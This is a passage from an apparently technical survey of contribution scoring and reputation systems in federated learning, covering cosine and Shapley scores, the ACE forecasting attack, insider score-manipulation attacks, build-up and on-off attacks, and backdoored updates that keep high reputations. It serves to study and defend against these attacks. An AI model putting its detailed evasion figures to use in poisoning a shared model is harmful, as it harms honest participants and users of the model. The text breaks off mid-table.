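$$s_i = \cos(\Delta_i, \Delta) = \frac{\Delta_i \cdot \Delta}{\|\Delta_i\|\,\|\Delta\|}$$

The cosine score is 1 for an update in the same direction as the combined update, 0 for one at right angles to it and −1 for one in the opposite direction. FLTrust also uses the cosine, but compares each update with one that the server trained itself. *Towards Fair Graph Federated Learning via Incentive Mechanisms* (2023) treats the cosine as a quick-to-compute approximation to a kind of Shapley value, in which the value of a group of clients is the similarity between the group's update and the combined update of all clients.

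| Score | Held-out data | Models to test per round | Credit for data that others also have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in loss | Needed | $n+1$ | Full |
| Leave-one-out | Needed | $n+1$ | Almost none |
| Shapley value from stored updates | Needed | $2^n$ | Shared |
| GTG-Shapley | Needed | A sample of the $2^n$ | Shared |
| Cosine similarity | Not needed | None | More than for unusual data |

The last entry is the main objection to cosine similarity. Liu and colleagues argue that when participants have different data, those with complementary knowledge are often more valuable than those who resemble the rest. In tests by Jaramillo Velez and colleagues, rankings by cosine similarity barely correlated with Shapley rankings (0.00 to 0.21). Their printed formula compares whole models, which are all similar after one round, so comparing only the updates might work better.

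Pejo and colleagues found a similar disagreement when five participants trained an image classifier, with results averaged over ten repetitions. One participant held 51.1 per cent of the data. A cosine-based score gave it 55.6 per cent of the total credit, while GTG-Shapley gave it 18.7 per cent, slightly less than an equal share. An operator who paid by score would pay this participant about three times as much using the cosine-based score as using GTG-Shapley.

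Cosine similarity was better at identifying bad data. In another test, the first of five participants had correct labels, and the others had 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent of their labels randomised. The cosine-based credit fell steadily from 21.5 per cent for the first participant to 17.3 per cent for the last. GTG-Shapley gave the highest credit, 21.8 per cent, to the participant with 75 per cent of its labels randomised. Its scores also varied a lot between repetitions, so it could hardly distinguish the participants.

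### A score that depends on its own weights

The combined update is not an independent standard. It depends on the aggregation weights, and in a reputation scheme the weights depend on the scores. Xu and Lyu (2021), in *A Reputation Mechanism Is All You Need*, propose a scheme called RFFL in which this is easy to see. The server scales all updates to the same length, combines them using reputations as weights, and scores each one against the result:

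$$\Delta = \sum_i r_i\,\frac{\Delta_i}{\|\Delta_i\|}, \qquad s_i = \cos(\Delta_i, \Delta)$$

These scores help determine the reputations for the next round. A participant with a high reputation pulls the combined update towards its own update and gets a higher score as a result.

Suppose ten participants start with equal weights. Six send updates in one direction and four send updates at right angles to it. The combined update contains six parts of the first direction to four of the second, so the scores are in the ratio 3 to 2. If the server uses these scores as the next weights, the ratio becomes 9 to 4 in the following round, then 27 to 8. The smaller group's share of the total weight falls from 40 per cent to 31, then 23, and after five rounds it is 8 per cent. Averaging each score with past ones, as RFFL does, slows the decline, but the share still approaches zero.

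The calculation gives the same result whichever group is right. The four could be clinics with unusual patients or the only honest participants, facing six Sybils. With five participants on each side, the scores would have the same ratio as the weights, so a group that started with an advantage would keep it indefinitely.

Real updates usually point in partly similar directions, which makes the effect milder. If the cosine between the two groups' directions is 0.5, the smaller group settles at about 35 per cent of the weight instead of vanishing. The problem is therefore worst for participants whose data is least like everyone else's.

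Online rating systems had this problem earlier. *Iterative Filtering for a Dynamical Reputation System* (2007) describes a method that weights raters by how close their ratings are to the weighted averages, recalculates the averages, and repeats until the numbers settle. They are guaranteed to settle, but they can still be wrong if a large enough group of dishonest raters agree with each other. *Rating through Voting* (2012) separates the assessment of raters from the calculation of the final ratings, so that one doesn't feed back into the other.

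Scoring updates on held-out data can also let newcomers earn a higher weight in federated learning, but only with some scores. Suppose a newcomer's weight is 0.001. Removing its update from the weighted average changes almost nothing, so its leave-one-out score is close to zero however good its data is, and its weight stays low. Testing the update alone at full strength avoids this problem. The Shapley value falls in between because it includes the update's effect in small groups, where the update has more influence.

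The choice of aggregation rule also affects the scores. When Pejo and colleagues repeated the randomised-label test under Krum, which selects a single update, the cosine-based ranking roughly reversed. The participant with correct labels got the lowest credit, 18.8 per cent, while the two with the worst labels got 21.9 and 21.2 per cent. Pejo and colleagues suspect that Krum had trouble picking a good update because nearly all participants had some bad labels. If Krum picks a bad update, a score based on similarity to that update will reward other bad updates.

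GTG-Shapley may penalise an attacker less when it is combined with a robust aggregation rule. In a test with one participant who trained on flipped labels, the attacker's credit was 19.2 per cent under plain averaging, 19.8 under Krum and 21.0 under Zeno. These differences are small compared with the variation between repetitions, but they have a plausible explanation. If the rule discards the attacker's update, adding the attacker to a group does no damage, so it doesn't lower the attacker's score. With the cosine-based score, the attacker got the lowest credit under all three rules.

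### Predicting the next model

If similarity to the combined update brings a high score, a participant could skip the training and submit a guess at the combined update. *ACE* (Xu, Jia and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack that does this. The attacker needs only the shared models that the server sends to everyone, and no information about the other participants' updates or the server's held-out data.

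The simplest guess is that the next combined update will equal the last one. ACE improves on this by estimating how updates change as the model moves:

$$\hat{\Delta}_t = \Delta_{t-1} - H_t\,\Delta_{t-1}$$

Here $\Delta_{t-1}$ is the last change in the shared model and $H_t$ describes the curvature of the loss. If the slope has been getting gentler, for example, the predicted update is shorter than the last one. Calculating $H_t$ exactly would take a lot of computation, so the attacker estimates its effect from the last few models (three in most of the experiments) using L-BFGS, a standard method. If the correction is longer than the last update, the prediction is probably unreliable, so the attacker instead sends the last update with a little noise added. In one test, a prediction took 0.004 seconds, compared with 1.10 seconds for honest training.

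Xu and colleagues adapt the attack to the type of score. Against scores that use held-out data, the attacker can predict several steps ahead to imitate longer training. Against cosine similarity, it can multiply its update by a constant above 1, which pulls the combined update closer to its own. Xu and colleagues prove that this raises the score under ordinary weighted averaging. RFFL scales all updates to the same length, which should prevent the increase, but the attacker's share of the total credit still rose slightly in their RFFL experiments, in one case from 19.6 to 21.2 per cent.

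The main experiments had ten participants, 60 rounds and three image datasets. The data was divided equally, in unequal amounts, or so that some participants had fewer classes of image than others. The attacker was always the participant who would have scored lowest by training honestly. The five scoring methods were a Shapley value, leave-one-out, the held-out accuracy of each participant's own model, RFFL and another cosine-based method. The table gives the attacker's share of total credit under four of these methods, on a dataset of small photographs divided in unequal amounts. An equal share would be 10 per cent.

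| Score | Honest training | ACE | Rank with ACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | −2.4% | 13.7% | 2nd |
| Leave-one-out | −13.6% | 17.4% | 2nd |
| Held-out accuracy | 8.6% | 10.6% | 2nd |
| Cosine similarity (RFFL) | 4.5% | 19.6% | 1st |

Under held-out accuracy, the attacker moved from last place to second, though the gain looks small because that method gives everyone similar scores. With 50 participants, the attacker's share under RFFL rose from 0.7 to 6.4 per cent. ACE was less successful against the Shapley value when participants had different classes of image, and the attacker reached only fifth place.

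Prediction seems to matter. On a harder dataset with 200 classes, when contributions were scored by held-out accuracy, resending the last combined update left the attacker in last place, while ACE raised it to second. But under RFFL, simpler attacks sometimes raised the attacker's rank as much as ACE did. When all participants had similar data, padding the attacker's dataset with rotated and cropped copies of its own images occasionally worked slightly better than ACE.

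The attack hardly affects the model's accuracy. Across all combinations of dataset, data split and score, final accuracy was between 1.4 percentage points lower and 3.8 points higher than with honest training. The attacker's data was poor, so little is lost when its real update is missing. The server instead receives an approximation of what the whole group would have sent, including the participants with good data. The result is similar to that for free-riders who return the model unchanged, except that this attacker also gets a high score.

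Because the forged update is close to the average, defences that look for outliers don't find it. Xu and colleagues tested five defences and a random guess, giving each the number of attackers. The random guess would be right in six rounds out of 60. Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean, used as detectors, identified the attacker in at most about one round in 60, and the best of the other defences did so in about two. FoolsGold, which looks for participants who are suspiciously similar to each other, never identified the attacker.

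### What an attacker with inside knowledge can do

Pejo and colleagues study an attacker with far more information. It sees everyone else's updates before sending its own, and it has all or part of the server's held-out data. A participant could get this information by also running the server, or by working with the network provider to intercept updates. Pejo and colleagues acknowledge that this is a worst case. They target leave-one-out and GTG-Shapley because they regard ACE as an attack on cosine-based scores. However, Xu and colleagues had also fooled leave-one-out and a Shapley value without any of this information.

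In the first attack, *Self Improvement*, the attacker adjusts its update step by step to maximise its score. In the test, one of five participants attacked while the group trained on tabular census data. When it attacked in every round and the data was IID, its GTG-Shapley score more than tripled. Its leave-one-out score became about 22 times as large, though it started from almost zero. On non-IID data, the GTG-Shapley score rose by 39 per cent. The attack required the entire held-out dataset, and memory limits prevented a test on the larger image dataset.

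The second attack, *Targeted Decrease*, lowers the score of a chosen rival. The attacker looks for an update that minimises the rival's score while limiting how much the model's loss changes, and can do this with 1 to 3 per cent of the held-out data. On the non-IID census data, running the attack in every round lowered the rival's leave-one-out score by 0.26, whereas an attacker using Self Improvement gained only 0.008. On the IID census data, most of the changes were not statistically significant, because an update that hurts one participant hurts everyone when the data is IID.

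In every test, Targeted Decrease lowered the attacker's own score more than the rival's, so it only makes sense for someone who cares more about hurting a competitor than about their own reward. Any operator who monitors the model's loss would also notice the attack, because repeating it made the loss grow out of control despite the limit on damage in each round.

### When a fake score comes with a better model

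Self Improvement raises the attacker's score by improving the model on the agreed measure. Pejo and colleagues therefore question whether it attacks anything except the fairness of the rewards, and even suggest that the participant deserves its higher score. Their position is reasonable if the operator only wants to pay for a lower loss.

One problem is that the attacker trains on the examples the server uses for scoring, so they no longer show how the model performs on data it hasn't seen. A lower loss on them may partly reflect memorisation, in which case the operator is paying for an improvement that users won't get.

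*Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (Pejo, 2026) scored the same participants by their effect on the model's accuracy, equal treatment of different groups, stability under noisy inputs and resistance to deliberately misleading inputs. The four sets of scores were largely unrelated. Some participants who were valuable for accuracy were neutral or harmful on another measure, so an update designed to raise one score may not be good for the model overall.

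The case for rewarding ACE is weaker. Its forecast comes entirely from past versions of the shared model, so it gives the server no new information. It works only because other participants are still training on real data. If all ten participants sent forecasts, the model would keep moving along its old path without learning from anyone's data. If the operator divides a fixed budget by contribution score, the attacker's extra reward comes out of the honest participants' shares. Xu and colleagues give the example of banks that share the profits from a joint model, where those with good data might eventually leave.

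When scores set the aggregation weights, this may do no harm in the current round, because giving more weight to a forecast of the average mostly reinforces the average. But the attacker builds up a reputation without contributing any data, and can use it later to give a harmful update more influence.

The server has the same past models as the attacker, so it could try to remove the advantage of forecasting by calculating the prediction itself and giving credit only for improvements beyond it. None of the countermeasures that Xu and colleagues tested does this. This defense wouldn't stop Self Improvement, whose updates do lower the loss on the server's examples. To stop that attack, the server would have to keep its examples secret or draw new ones after the updates arrive, as Zeno does.

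## Turning a record of contributions into a weight

A contribution score covers a single round and is often wrong. A server can smooth out the errors by keeping a record of scores, but its designer has to decide what reputation a participant starts with, how much each new score changes it, how quickly old scores stop counting, and how to convert reputation into an aggregation weight.

### Updating a reputation

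Many schemes use an *exponential moving average*. After each round, the server replaces a participant's reputation $r$ using the new score $s$:

$$r \leftarrow \gamma r + (1-\gamma)s$$

The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly old scores lose influence. With $\gamma = 0.8$, the newest score makes up 20 per cent of the reputation, and a score loses half its influence in about three rounds. With $\gamma = 0.95$, losing half takes 13 or 14 rounds.

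The *Beta reputation* counts successes and failures instead. The server keeps two numbers for each participant, $a$ and $b$, which both start at 1. After a round with outcome $o$ (1 for good, 0 for bad), it calculates

$$a \leftarrow \lambda a + o, \qquad b \leftarrow \lambda b + (1-o), \qquad r = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the forgetting factor, and with $\lambda = 1$ the server does not discount past rounds. To recruit participants by auction, *Hire When You Need to* (2023) counts a round as good if the participant's model performs at least as well as the previous shared model. In *OpenCLAW-Nexus* (Jia, Xu and colleagues, 2026), at least three other participants test each update on separate parts of a public dataset and take a majority vote.

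Suppose hospitals A and B join a federation at the start and hospital C joins after round 3. A and C always do well. B does well for three rounds, but then a faulty scanner spoils its data. With a starting reputation of 0.5 and $\gamma = \lambda = 0.8$, their reputations change as follows, with the moving average first and the Beta reputation second.

| After round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
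| 3 | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.50 / 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.80 / 0.89 | 0.60 / 0.63 | 0.60 / 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.84 / 0.92 | 0.48 / 0.47 | 0.68 / 0.79 |
| 6 | 0.87 / 0.94 | 0.38 / 0.36 | 0.74 / 0.85 |

The Beta reputation moves faster at first because the starting counts are worth only two observations. C's first good round raises it by 0.19, compared with 0.10 for the moving average. The steps shrink as evidence accumulates, and in the long run the Beta reputation behaves exactly like a moving average with $\gamma = \lambda$.

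Jia and colleagues prefer the Beta version because $1/(a+b)$ also measures uncertainty. A newcomer and an old participant with a mixed record may both have a reputation of 0.5, but the newcomer's is less certain. Jia and colleagues set an uncertainty limit of 0.1 for sensitive decisions, and with their forgetting factor of 0.95, a participant needs 12 rounds to get below it. However, uncertainty doesn't affect the aggregation weight, so a newcomer immediately gets at least half the weight of an established participant with the same amount of data. Gauntlet uses OpenSkill, a rating system for games that also tracks uncertainty.

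The rate of forgetting can vary. *Reliable Federated Learning for Mobile Networks* (2019) divides a participant's history into recent and past periods and gives the recent one more weight. *Auction-Based Ex-Post-Payment Incentive Mechanism Design for Horizontal Federated Learning* (2022) makes the server forget faster during a run of good or bad results. If a new result normally has a weight of 20 per cent, that weight rises to about 37 per cent after four bad results in a row and approaches 50 per cent as the run continues. *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning* (2026) bases reputation on how often a robust filter accepts a participant's updates, and uses unequal steps so that trust builds slowly and falls quickly.

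### Converting reputation into weight

The simplest conversion makes weight proportional to reputation. *Softmax* uses exponentials instead:

$$\text{proportion: } \frac{r_k}{\sum_j r_j}, \qquad \text{softmax: } \frac{e^{r_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly softmax favours the participants with the highest reputations. A server can also exclude everyone whose reputation is below a threshold, or keep only the $k$ participants with the highest reputations (top-$k$ selection). The next table shows the results of applying each method to the three hospitals' moving averages after round 6.

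| Conversion | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportion | 44% | 19% | 37% |
| Softmax, $\tau = 1$ | 40% | 25% | 35% |
| Softmax, $\tau = 0.1$ | 77% | 1% | 22% |
| Threshold of 0.5, then proportion | 54% | 0% | 46% |
| Top two, equal weights | 50% | 0% | 50% |

Softmax works with negative scores, which leave-one-out and the Shapley value can both produce, whereas proportional weighting needs scores floored at or above zero. But at low temperatures softmax turns small differences in score into large differences in weight. A and C have been equally good in every round they took part in, yet at $\tau = 0.1$ A gets more than three times C's weight.

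Proportional weights are gentler, but they never quite remove anyone. Jia and colleagues make the weight proportional to $n_k r_k$, dataset size times reputation, as does *FLARE* (2025). Jia and colleagues expect honest reputations to approach 1 and hostile ones to approach 0, leaving only the honest participants' average. This assumes that the votes on updates are correct, but they estimate that the majority vote could be wrong up to 17 per cent of the time. At that rate, a participant whose updates are always harmful settles at a reputation of about 0.17, and one whose updates are always helpful at 0.83. If a fifth of the participants are hostile and everyone has the same amount of data, the hostile ones keep about 5 per cent of the weight. They can regain a fifth of the weight by declaring five times as much data as they have. The 2022 auction scheme leaves dataset size out of the weight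 because participants are likely to lie about it.

Thresholds and top-$k$ selection remove bad participants, but they make mistakes harder to correct. *Blockchain-empowered Federated Learning* (2024), a survey, notes that some schemes use reputation to choose who takes part and others use it to set weights. If the server chooses before training, anyone it leaves out has no update to score. Suppose it picks the top two hospitals each round. When C arrives, A and B have reputations of 0.74 and C has 0.5, so C has to wait until B falls below 0.5, after round 5. If B's scanner had kept working, C would never have been picked.

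### Average quality or total work

A reputation can measure how good a participant's updates usually are or how much useful work the participant has done in total. Suppose one hospital has taken part in 100 rounds with an average score of 0.6, and another in 10 rounds with an average of 0.9. The second hospital gets 60 per cent of the weight if weight is proportional to the average score, but only 13 per cent if it is proportional to the sum of scores.

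*Efficient Core-selecting Incentive Mechanism for Data Sharing in Federated Learning* (2023) weights each participant in proportion to its reputation, which is the total surplus credited to it over all rounds so far, with a small positive minimum.

Whether the server sums or averages past contributions matters a great deal when one party can use several names. If a party does 60 units of work, the sum is 60 whether it uses one name or does 10 units under each of six. With averages, each of the six names can have the same reputation as the single one, so together they get six times the weight. The sum only prevents this if the server verifies that the work is real and distinct. Otherwise, the party can submit the same 60 units under all six names.

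Whether a reputation measures the quality of a participant's updates or its total work depends on what the score measures. The update formula alone doesn't settle this, because if a participant starts at zero and scores zero in the rounds it misses, its moving average is $(1-\gamma)$ times a sum of its scores in which older scores count for less. Cosine similarity doesn't depend on how much data was used to compute an update, so a record of cosines measures quality. Shapley values divide up the improvement that the whole group achieved, so a record of them is closer to a measure of total work.

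Ghosh, Basu and colleagues (2024), in *History-Aware and Dynamic Client Contribution in Federated Learning*, justify adding up Shapley values across rounds when only some participants take part in each round. Given the previous model, a round's improvement depends only on the updates received in that round, so they show that an absent participant's Shapley value for the round is zero. They also show that a participant's total is the sum of its values from each round, plus an equal share of the starting model's value.

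Ghosh and colleagues also keep the values from each round, because a total doesn't show when a participant's behaviour changed. In one test, one of four participants randomly mislabelled half its data during a certain period. A statistical method for finding sudden changes gave an average probability of 0.91 that a change occurred within that period. With two dishonest participants out of eight, the average was 0.82. All the participants had similar data, so the tests didn't check whether an honest participant with unusual data would confuse the method. They leave it to future work to set aggregation weights from this history.

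### Xu and Lyu's scheme

Xu and Lyu's RFFL is an early scheme that bases reputation on average quality. The server scores each update by its cosine similarity to the combined update and keeps a moving average of each participant's scores, with $\gamma = 0.95$. It permanently removes any of the $N$ participants whose reputation falls below $1/(3N)$, a third of an equal share.

The same reputation determines the reward, which is a better or worse copy of the model. If the model has $D$ parameters, participant $i$ receives only the largest

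$$D \times \frac{r_i}{\max_j r_j}$$

entries of the combined update, minus its own contribution. A participant with half the top reputation gets half the entries. Everyone also applies their own local update, so participants end up with different models. When ten participants held different amounts of handwritten-digit data, the correlation between how well each did alone and how well its final model did was 0.98, compared with 0.77 under plain averaging.

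In Xu and Lyu's experiments, free-riders who sent random numbers were gone within five rounds. With a $\gamma$ of 0.95, a free-rider who starts at $1/N$ and always scores zero should take 22 rounds to fall below the threshold. The response was probably faster because reputations always add up to 1, while each cosine can be as high as 1. Suppose ten honest participants score 0.9 and two free-riders score 0. After one update the reputations add up to 1.4, and scaling them back to 1 leaves the free-riders with 68 per cent of their previous reputation instead of 95. They fall below the threshold after three rounds. Past scores lose influence faster when there are more participants, so the nominal $\gamma$ is a poor guide to how long a good or bad record lasts.

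RFFL was less successful against participants who labelled ones as sevens. They labelled the other nine digits correctly, so their updates were similar enough to the rest to stay above the threshold. In a test with 11 of these attackers and 10 honest participants, the server gradually removed the honest participants, leaving the attackers to train the shared model. The honest participants then trained alone, so the attack no longer affected them. The reported results, 93.5 per cent accuracy and no ones misread as sevens, describe their separate models rather than the shared one.

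### Secure-CHG

*Secure-CHG* (Che, Wang and colleagues, 2026) doesn't rely on similarity between updates throughout training, because honest updates shrink and become mostly noise as a model converges, so a small hostile update no longer stands out. In the main test, two of ten participants labelled dogs as cats. Multi-Krum worked at first but stopped protecting the model after about 20 rounds, and the attack succeeded 42 per cent of the time over the next 30 rounds.

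Each participant sends the server its update, the gradient of the model's last layer, $g_k$, and its *hardness* $h_k$, which is the model's loss on the participant's own data. The server then processes them as follows:

1. Early in training, it discards updates that point away from the average update. It compares the last-layer gradients of the remaining participants and discards those in the lowest quarter of a running similarity score.
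2. It calculates a contribution score for each remaining participant.
3. It turns the scores into shares of the current round's credit and updates each participant's reputation.
4. It combines the share and the reputation into an aggregation weight.

The filters in step 1 discard about a quarter of the participants every round, even if nobody is hostile. The server turns the filters off once progress slows, for instance when the latest drop in loss is less than half the average drop over the last five rounds. It turns them back on only if the loss rises sharply.

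The contribution score is a Shapley value, but the value of a group isn't its accuracy on held-out data. The server multiplies each last-layer gradient by the hardness, $x_k = h_k g_k$, and values a group $S$ at

$$U(S) = \|\bar{x}\|^2 - \|\bar{x}_S - \bar{x}\|^2$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average over all participants and $\bar{x}_S$ the average over the group. A group has a high value if its average is close to everyone's. This function is simple enough for the Shapley value to have an exact formula, so the server doesn't have to go through every group.

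Suppose that late in training, eight honest participants have almost no loss left, so their $x_k$ are close to zero. Two attackers still have high loss because their labels are false and the model is mostly right, and both have the same $x_k$ of length 1. The Shapley values are then about 0.02 for each honest participant and −0.06 for each attacker. However, participants report their own hardness, and the scheme doesn't check it. An attacker who reports a loss near zero also gets an $x_k$ near zero, and so the same score as an honest participant.

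To get the shares, the server takes logarithms of the scores to reduce the influence of extreme values, sets the weakest to zero, and scales the rest to add up to 1. If $q_k$ is participant $k$'s share, the reputation $T_k$ and the final weight are

$$T_k \leftarrow 0.9\,T_k + 0.1\,q_k, \qquad \text{weight}_k \propto \max\big(0,\; q_k + c\,(T_k - \bar{T})\big)$$

Here $\bar{T}$ is the average reputation and $c$ sets how much reputation matters. Suppose three participants have current shares of 0, 0.5 and 0.5, updated reputations of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and $c = 0.5$. Their weights are 8, 48 and 43 per cent. The first participant still gets some weight from its reputation, even though its current share is zero. Che and colleagues say that an update the filters reject should get zero weight, so the server would have to set that weight to zero separately after applying the formula.

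The filters turn out to be essential. The table shows averages over rounds 21 to 50 of the dogs-and-cats test.

| Method | Attack success | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 47.1% | 60.5% |
| Contribution scores without filters | 67.3% | 52.6% |
| Filters only | 33.1% | 61.3% |
| Secure-CHG | 18.8% | 60.5% |

Weighting by contribution alone was worse than having no defence. Che and colleagues explain that attackers scored highly early on, before the model had settled, and so gained influence over its later development. The choice of filter also matters, since combining the same scores with Krum on images of surface defects gave an attack success rate of 53.9 per cent, compared with 40.8 for plain averaging and 24.9 for Secure-CHG.

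### Honest participants with rare data

A reputation system can permanently exclude a participant because of a scoring error. Suppose nine of ten clinics have similar patients and score 0.8 each round, while the tenth treats a rare disease and scores 0.2. In the long run, the tenth clinic's share of the total reputation is 2.7 per cent. Xu and Lyu's threshold for ten participants is 3.3 per cent, so the server would permanently remove the only clinic with data on the disease. Their experiments don't test this case. In their five-participant digit test with unequal classes, for example, one participant had all ten digits, so no other participant had a digit that was missing from everyone else's data.

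Using Shapley values doesn't solve the problem. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Is Shapley Value fair?*, study participants who own all or most of the examples of some class, whom they call Mavericks. They argue that a Maverick's Shapley value is below average early in training, because its update differs so much from the others, and only later rises to about the same level as everyone else's. They consider even this later level unfair, since Mavericks usually hold more data. This assumes that credit should be proportional to dataset size, which is debatable, but the low early scores are a problem either way, because a server that selects participants by reputation will leave Mavericks out while reputations are still being formed.

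Their remedy selects participants by comparing each one's mix of classes with the overall mix, and favours Mavericks when the model most needs their classes. With federated averaging, it reached its target accuracy at least 26.9 per cent faster than existing methods. However, it assumes all participants are honest, and an attacker could claim to have rare data. *Maverick-Aware Shapley Valuation for Client Selection in Federated Learning* (2024) instead calculates a separate Shapley value for each class and adds these up over the rounds. This lets a participant earn credit for one rare class, provided the server can measure accuracy on that class.

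Another approach rewards updates that differ from the others. In *Fair Federated Medical Image Segmentation via Client Contribution Estimation* (2023), a participant whose update points the same way as everyone else's gets a gradient score of zero, because it adds no new direction. Under RFFL the same update would get the highest possible score. Rewarding difference helps the rare-disease clinic, but it would help an attacker, whose updates are also different. The medical scheme adds a second measure, which tests a model built without the participant on that participant's own data, but an attacker controls that data too.

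Che and colleagues criticise similarity scores for rewarding conformity, but hardness has a similar flaw. A clinic with difficult cases and an attacker with false labels may both have a high loss because the shared model doesn't fit their data. Che and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the problem of telling the two apart to future work.

### Records and secure aggregation

A server that uses secure aggregation can't see the individual updates that most reputations depend on. The server may have to use secure aggregation anyway, because an update can reveal the data behind it. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues point out that exposing individual gradients is often illegal in regulated settings.

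Some scores can still be computed. Besides Everybody-Else, Jaramillo Velez and colleagues propose Fair-Private. It averages a participant's leave-one-out score with the improvement from adding only that participant's update to the starting model, then scales all participants' scores so that they add up to the value of the final model. Like leave-one-out under secure aggregation, it relies on each participant to report its own score.

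Even with reliable scores, the server would have trouble applying the weights. It can't multiply an update it can't see, so each participant would have to multiply its own update by its assigned weight before hiding it. An attacker with a reputation of 0.05 could use a weight of 1 instead. Because the server would see only the total, it would need some cryptographic proof that each hidden update was scaled correctly.

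Some schemes let the server see individual updates but add noise to them, or to the training that produces them. Jia and colleagues do this with *differential privacy*, which limits how much any one training example can affect what a participant sends. The limit depends on a number called $\varepsilon$, and smaller values mean more privacy. In their main experiment, $\varepsilon$ was 14.7 in the worst case. Apart from a small allowed failure probability, one example could then make a given outcome up to about 2.4 million times more likely, which is a very weak guarantee.

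A participant's privacy loss also grows with each round it joins. Jia and colleagues choose participants partly by reputation, and the one chosen most often took part in 56 of the 100 rounds. In a scheme like this, participants with good reputations lose the most privacy.

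## Earning a good record and then attacking

A reputation system relies on participants continuing to behave as they have so far. In a *build-up attack*, a participant contributes honestly until its reputation is high and then sends harmful updates. The honest phase improves the model, but the attacker may not mind. Bagdasaryan and colleagues' backdoor, for example, works best late in training, so an attacker using it already has a reason to wait.

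### Twenty good rounds and six bad ones

Suppose the server keeps a moving average with $\gamma = 0.9$, starts everyone at 0.5, and gives a good update a score of 1 and a harmful one a score of 0. After $n$ good rounds, a participant's reputation is

$$r_n = 1 - 0.5 \times 0.9^n$$

which is 0.94 after 20 rounds. Each harmful round then multiplies it by 0.9, so it takes six of them to bring it below 0.5. If the server excludes anyone below 0.5, the attacker has six harmful rounds, with weights of 0.94, 0.85, 0.76, 0.68, 0.62 and 0.55. These add up to 4.4.

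An attacker who attacks immediately has a weight of 0.5 in its first round and is then excluded. One who behaves honestly for twenty rounds first therefore gets almost nine times as much harmful weight. Without the exclusion threshold, the totals would approach 9.4 for the patient attacker and 5 for the impatient one. Starting newcomers at 0.05 would change these totals to 8.8 and 0.5, so a low newcomer weight does little against an attacker who waits.

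An update's weight limits the damage it can do only if the server also limits its length. Suppose the server does, and the attacker is one of ten participants with the same record. In the first harmful round the attacker has a tenth of the total weight, as it would without a reputation system. Its shares over the six rounds add up to 47 per cent of one round's weight, compared with 60 per cent if all weights were equal. Most of the benefit of reputation comes later, once the server has excluded the attacker.

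Waiting much longer than 20 rounds helps the attacker little, because a moving average can't exceed 1. Waiting helps more with other kinds of record. If reputation is a plain average over all rounds, an attacker with 200 good rounds can follow them with 200 harmful ones before its reputation falls below 0.5. If reputation is a running total, harmful rounds that score zero don't reduce it.

*Secure and Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Co-Utility* (2021) tested a participant that turned malicious at epoch 100 of 500. The participant's reputation fell quickly at first but didn't settle at the level of the other bad participants until about epoch 260.

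A good record can also help an attacker damage others' reputations. *Adaptive Trust Consensus for Blockchain IoT* (2025) describes this attack in networks of connected devices rather than in federated learning. Sleeper nodes earn trust and then give honest nodes bad ratings, which count for more because of that trust. *Hybrid Reputation Aggregation* (2025) warns that if participants in federated learning grade one another, they could collude to vote each other up.

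### Alternating good and bad rounds

An attacker can spread its harmful updates over many rounds instead of using up its good record all at once. If it attacks in a randomly chosen share $p$ of rounds, its long-run average reputation is $1-p$ and its harmful weight per round is $p(1-p)$.

| Share of harmful rounds | Long-run reputation | Harmful weight per 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 9 |
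| 30% | 0.7 | 21 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 25 |
| 70% | 0.3 | 21 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

The patient attacker above could never exceed a total harmful weight of 9.4, while one who attacks in half the rounds passes that figure after about 38 rounds and can continue indefinitely. A reputation threshold of 0.5 doesn't stop this either. An attacker who repeats two good rounds and one harmful one keeps its reputation between 0.63 and 0.70, and still adds a harmful weight of 23 every 100 rounds.

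Few experiments have tested such attacks on reputation-based federated learning. In *Attacks against Federated Learning Defense Systems and their Mitigation*, Lewis, Varadharajan and Noman (2023) studied *on-off attacks*, in which a participant switches between honest training and either mislabelling data or free-riding. They showed that these attacks evaded several well-known defences that scale down anomalous updates, and proposed a defence called Viceroy.

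A fixed attack schedule may understate the danger. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to evade*, built an attacker that decides each round whether to attack. It can't see its own reputation, so it plans under uncertainty by simulating possible sequences of honest and harmful rounds before choosing. In a test on handwritten digits, a fifth of the participants were attackers and the server used a reputation defence called MAB-RFL. The new attack cut accuracy to 26.6 per cent, compared with 92.7 per cent under a fixed attack and 89.8 per cent under an older adaptive attack.

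### Harm that doesn't lower the score

The harmful updates discussed so far all received low scores. A backdoored update may not, because it can leave the loss on held-out data unchanged, or even lower it if the attacker also trains on useful data. The attacker's reputation then approaches 1 and stays there, even though the attacker submits a backdoored update in every round. Forgetting old scores faster or penalizing bad scores more harshly has no effect, because the attacker never receives a bad score.

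*Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning* tested this with 20 participants, six of whom tried to insert a backdoor partway through training. One of the defences, AutoDFL, scores each update by how much it improves accuracy and loss, and keeps the best 13. On traffic signs with IID data, it caught only 18 per cent of the harmful updates in one backdoor attack. Discarding seven updates at random would have caught 35 per cent, so the harmful updates seem to have generally scored higher than the honest ones. But on IID photographs, AutoDFL caught 93 per cent of the harmful updates in the same attack. When participants' data differed, it caught between 39 and 54 per cent across three datasets and two backdoor attacks.

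In a simulation based on these detection rates, attackers in the non-IID case ended with a reputation of about 0.4, roughly half that of honest participants. Multi-Krum caught at least 96 per cent of the same backdoor updates because it compares the updates themselves, but it also discarded about a quarter of the honest ones.

Comparing updates can fail too. *FLARE* combines measures of consistency, statistical abnormality and participation. In one test, colluding attackers estimated the normal range of honest updates and stayed within it. With 20 per cent attackers, accuracy was 86.3 per cent on handwritten digits but only 29.3 on small photographs and 22.6 on house numbers. (The same three figures also appear in the paper as detection scores, so one set is probably a misprint. On either reading, the defence failed on two of the three datasets.)

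### Forgetting faster

When harmful updates do get low scores, the simplest remedy is a smaller $\gamma$. The next table shows the 20-round build-up for three values of $\gamma$. The last column gives the standard deviation of an honest participant's reputation if the server wrongly gives that participant a score of 0 in one round out of six.

| $\gamma$ | Harmful rounds before exclusion | Harmful weight | Good rounds to go from 0.5 to 0.9 | Variation in an honest reputation |
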